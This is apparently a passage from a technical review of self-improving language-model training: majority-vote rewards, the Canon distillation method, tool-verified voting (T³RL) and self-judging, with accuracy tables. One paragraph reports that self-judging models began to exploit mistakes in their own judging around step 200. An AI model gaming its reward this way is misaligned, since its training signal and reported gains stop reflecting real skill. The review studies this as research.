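Canon, a method from Gkountouras and colleagues, uses the winning solution as a guide instead of a text to copy. The model writes 32 solutions to a question, and the program selects the one with the highest average log-probability per token from those that reach the majority answer. It then puts this solution, labeled as correct, into the prompt of a frozen copy of the model, called the teacher.

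At each token position in the 32 original solutions, the teacher computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens, without writing any text of its own. The model being trained computes its own probabilities at the same positions without seeing the reference solution, and training moves them towards the teacher's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between the two distributions by averaging the KL divergence of each from their midpoint.

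In the restaurant problem, ordinary finetuning would not use a path that leaves out the appetizer. With Canon, the teacher's prompt includes a solution with a food total of 90 dollars. The losing path then helps teach the correction, because the teacher can give more probability to adding the missing 10 dollars at the point where the path goes wrong.

This made a large difference on the 83 AMC problems. Finetuning on all the winning paths from questions with a vote share of at least 50 percent raised single-sample accuracy only from 66.0 to 66.5 percent. Finetuning on the same reference solutions that Canon used raised it to 67.4 percent. Canon reached 76.5 percent, or 73.0 percent without the losing paths. The content of the reference solution also mattered. Accuracy reached 69.5 percent when the teacher's prompt included only the majority answer, and 69.9 percent when it included a solution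 to a different question.

The model also became more consistent, with an average vote share of 81 percent on AMC, up from 68 percent. Its majority accuracy and coverage changed as follows:

| Test | Questions | Majority accuracy, 32 paths | Coverage, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 83 | 83.1% → 85.5% | 85.5% → 90.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7% → 60.0% | 56.7% → 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 43.3% → 46.7% | 46.7% → 63.3% |
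| GPQA | 198 | 62.1% → 64.7% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.4% → 95.2% | 97.2% → 96.8% |

Majority accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.3 points on the first four tests, but single-sample accuracy stayed below the first vote on all five. The changes in the vote involve very few questions, and the net gain on each AIME test is one question. On AMC, three majorities changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The corresponding numbers were three and two on AIME 2024, and 13 and eight on GPQA. Across these three tests, 19 majorities improved and 11 got worse. Thirty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

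The evidence for wider coverage is somewhat stronger. In a new test with 64 attempts per AMC problem, coverage rose from 86.7 to 94.0 percent. The trained model had higher coverage at every reported number of attempts, so its greater consistency had not yet reduced its coverage. Consistency and coverage can rise together because a model may give the right answer more reliably to questions it already solves while producing its first correct answers to others.

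The limit on solution length may explain part of the new coverage. On AIME 2024, the untrained model's vote was right on every question that had at least one correct solution, so the questions whose majorities later became right had no correct solutions in the first test. The tests cut solutions off at 4,608 tokens, and lowering that limit to 3,072 reduced the untrained model's accuracy on AMC from 66.0 to 57.3 percent. If training made solutions shorter, some questions may have become solvable because the model finished within the limit.

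Canon also didn't correct wrong answers that the model gave consistently. Across 12 combinations of models and tests, single-sample accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the most common answer was right but had less than half of the votes, and fell by 3.0 points where a wrong answer had at least half. Only 41 of the 1,493 cases were of the second kind, which helps to explain why the average result was good.

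Repeating the process added little accuracy. A second round raised accuracy on AMC from 76.5 to 77.4 percent, and a third brought it back to 76.4 percent. The gains stopped even though the model could still have learned from the vote. After the second round, a 64-path vote was right on 85.5 percent of the problems, about 10 points more than a single path in the same test.

### Conditions behind the gains and collapses

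The results look less contradictory when set beside the number of questions and votes in each run. Here, one vote means one majority answer to one question:

| Study | Questions | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gkountouras and colleagues, AMC | 83 | 83 | Majority accuracy rose slightly |
| Zuo and colleagues, MATH-500 | 500 | 5,000 | One path surpassed the first vote |
| Wilson and colleagues | 5,120 | 5,120 | Majority accuracy rose on other problems |
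| He and colleagues, mostly wrong majorities | 32 | 19,200 | Accuracy rose on other problems |
| He and colleagues, larger subsets | 512 or more | 19,200 | Collapse |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO | 17,398 | 6,400 to 9,600 at the peak | Collapse after the peak |

The successful runs either took fewer votes or used very few questions. Neither factor alone explains all the successes, since the run with 32 questions took as many votes as the runs that collapsed. That run fits the earlier suggestion that a model can settle on an answer to each question separately when the set is small.

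The starting model matters too. Canon did not change majority accuracy on AMC for Qwen3.5-9B or SmolLM3-3B, two of the other models that Gkountouras and colleagues tested. How long models lasted also varied widely in the comparison by He and colleagues.

The update rule may matter most. Canon's teacher stays frozen throughout a round. When Gkountouras and colleagues let the teacher change along with the model, training collapsed within five steps and accuracy fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues had earlier also found that fixed labels make training more stable. But fixed labels can become less useful. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current model's votes with those of the original model. The original model's labels were almost as accurate, but they provided only 63 percent of the useful training signal that true answers would have given, compared with 98 percent for the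 current model's votes.

### Checks from outside the vote

A check that doesn't depend on an answer's popularity can correct a majority directly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of vote-rewarded training called T³RL, in which a language model turns each solution into a short program. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes, typically five. Suppose six solutions give 3 as the greatest common divisor of 315 and 108, three give the correct answer, 9, and two of those three pass the check. With five votes for each verified solution, 9 wins by 11 votes to six.

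T³RL did better than ordinary vote-rewarded training in all 15 comparisons, across five models and three mathematics tests. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 was 20.8 percent, compared with 15.8 percent under ordinary training. The gains on AMC and MATH-500 were 2.0 and 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs.

The check seems to raise the limit that voting sets. Before training, a 16-path vote that took the checks into account scored 20.8 percent on AIME 2024 and 51.5 percent on AMC. After training with T³RL, a single path scored 20.8 and 50.9 percent, about the same as that vote.

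Another model wrote the checking programs in these runs, but its mathematical knowledge probably wasn't the main source of the gains. When Qwen3-4B wrote its own checks, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36.4 to 39.8 percent, compared with 40.0 percent when the outside model wrote them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also kept most of its gain, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. Running the programs supplies information that a vote lacks, even if the same model writes them. The checks were only 73 to 75 percent accurate in the three cases measured, which is why they add weight to an answer instead of deciding it.

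The benefit was much larger on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A solver program can check these puzzles exactly. Accuracy fell from 52.1 percent to 48.6 percent with ordinary votes, but rose from 52.1 percent to 78.5 percent with checks.

These experiments show higher accuracy and less variation between runs, but they are too short to establish that checks delay a collapse. He and colleagues come closer with Countdown, a puzzle where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 8, for example, it can reach 23 by calculating 3 × 5 + 8. The model has to search for the expression, but checking it takes only two calculations.

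In one experiment, two Qwen3 base models judged their own solutions and were trained with those verdicts as rewards. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the models began to exploit mistakes in the judging. The rewards' accuracy then recovered, and the models kept finding more correct solutions. Training on self-judgements did much better than rewarding confidence. However, the experiment didn't compare self-judging with majority voting, so it doesn't directly show that self-judging keeps improving a model after voting plateaus.

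A model that checks its own answers gains no outside information, and whether the checking helps depends on the task and the model. In earlier work by Song and colleagues, self-judging stopped helping on GSM8K within two or three rounds. On Countdown, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two judging prompts. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent.

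True answers don't always produce better training data than majority votes. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to choose the better of two responses to a question about an image. For questions with short answers, they built the pairs from either majority answers or true answers. After a few rounds, the model trained on majority answers scored about 9 percent higher on the two most relevant measures. The majority method had kept more training examples, and its lead shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers made the amounts equal. The gains were still largest in the first round and had mostly faded after the fourth.
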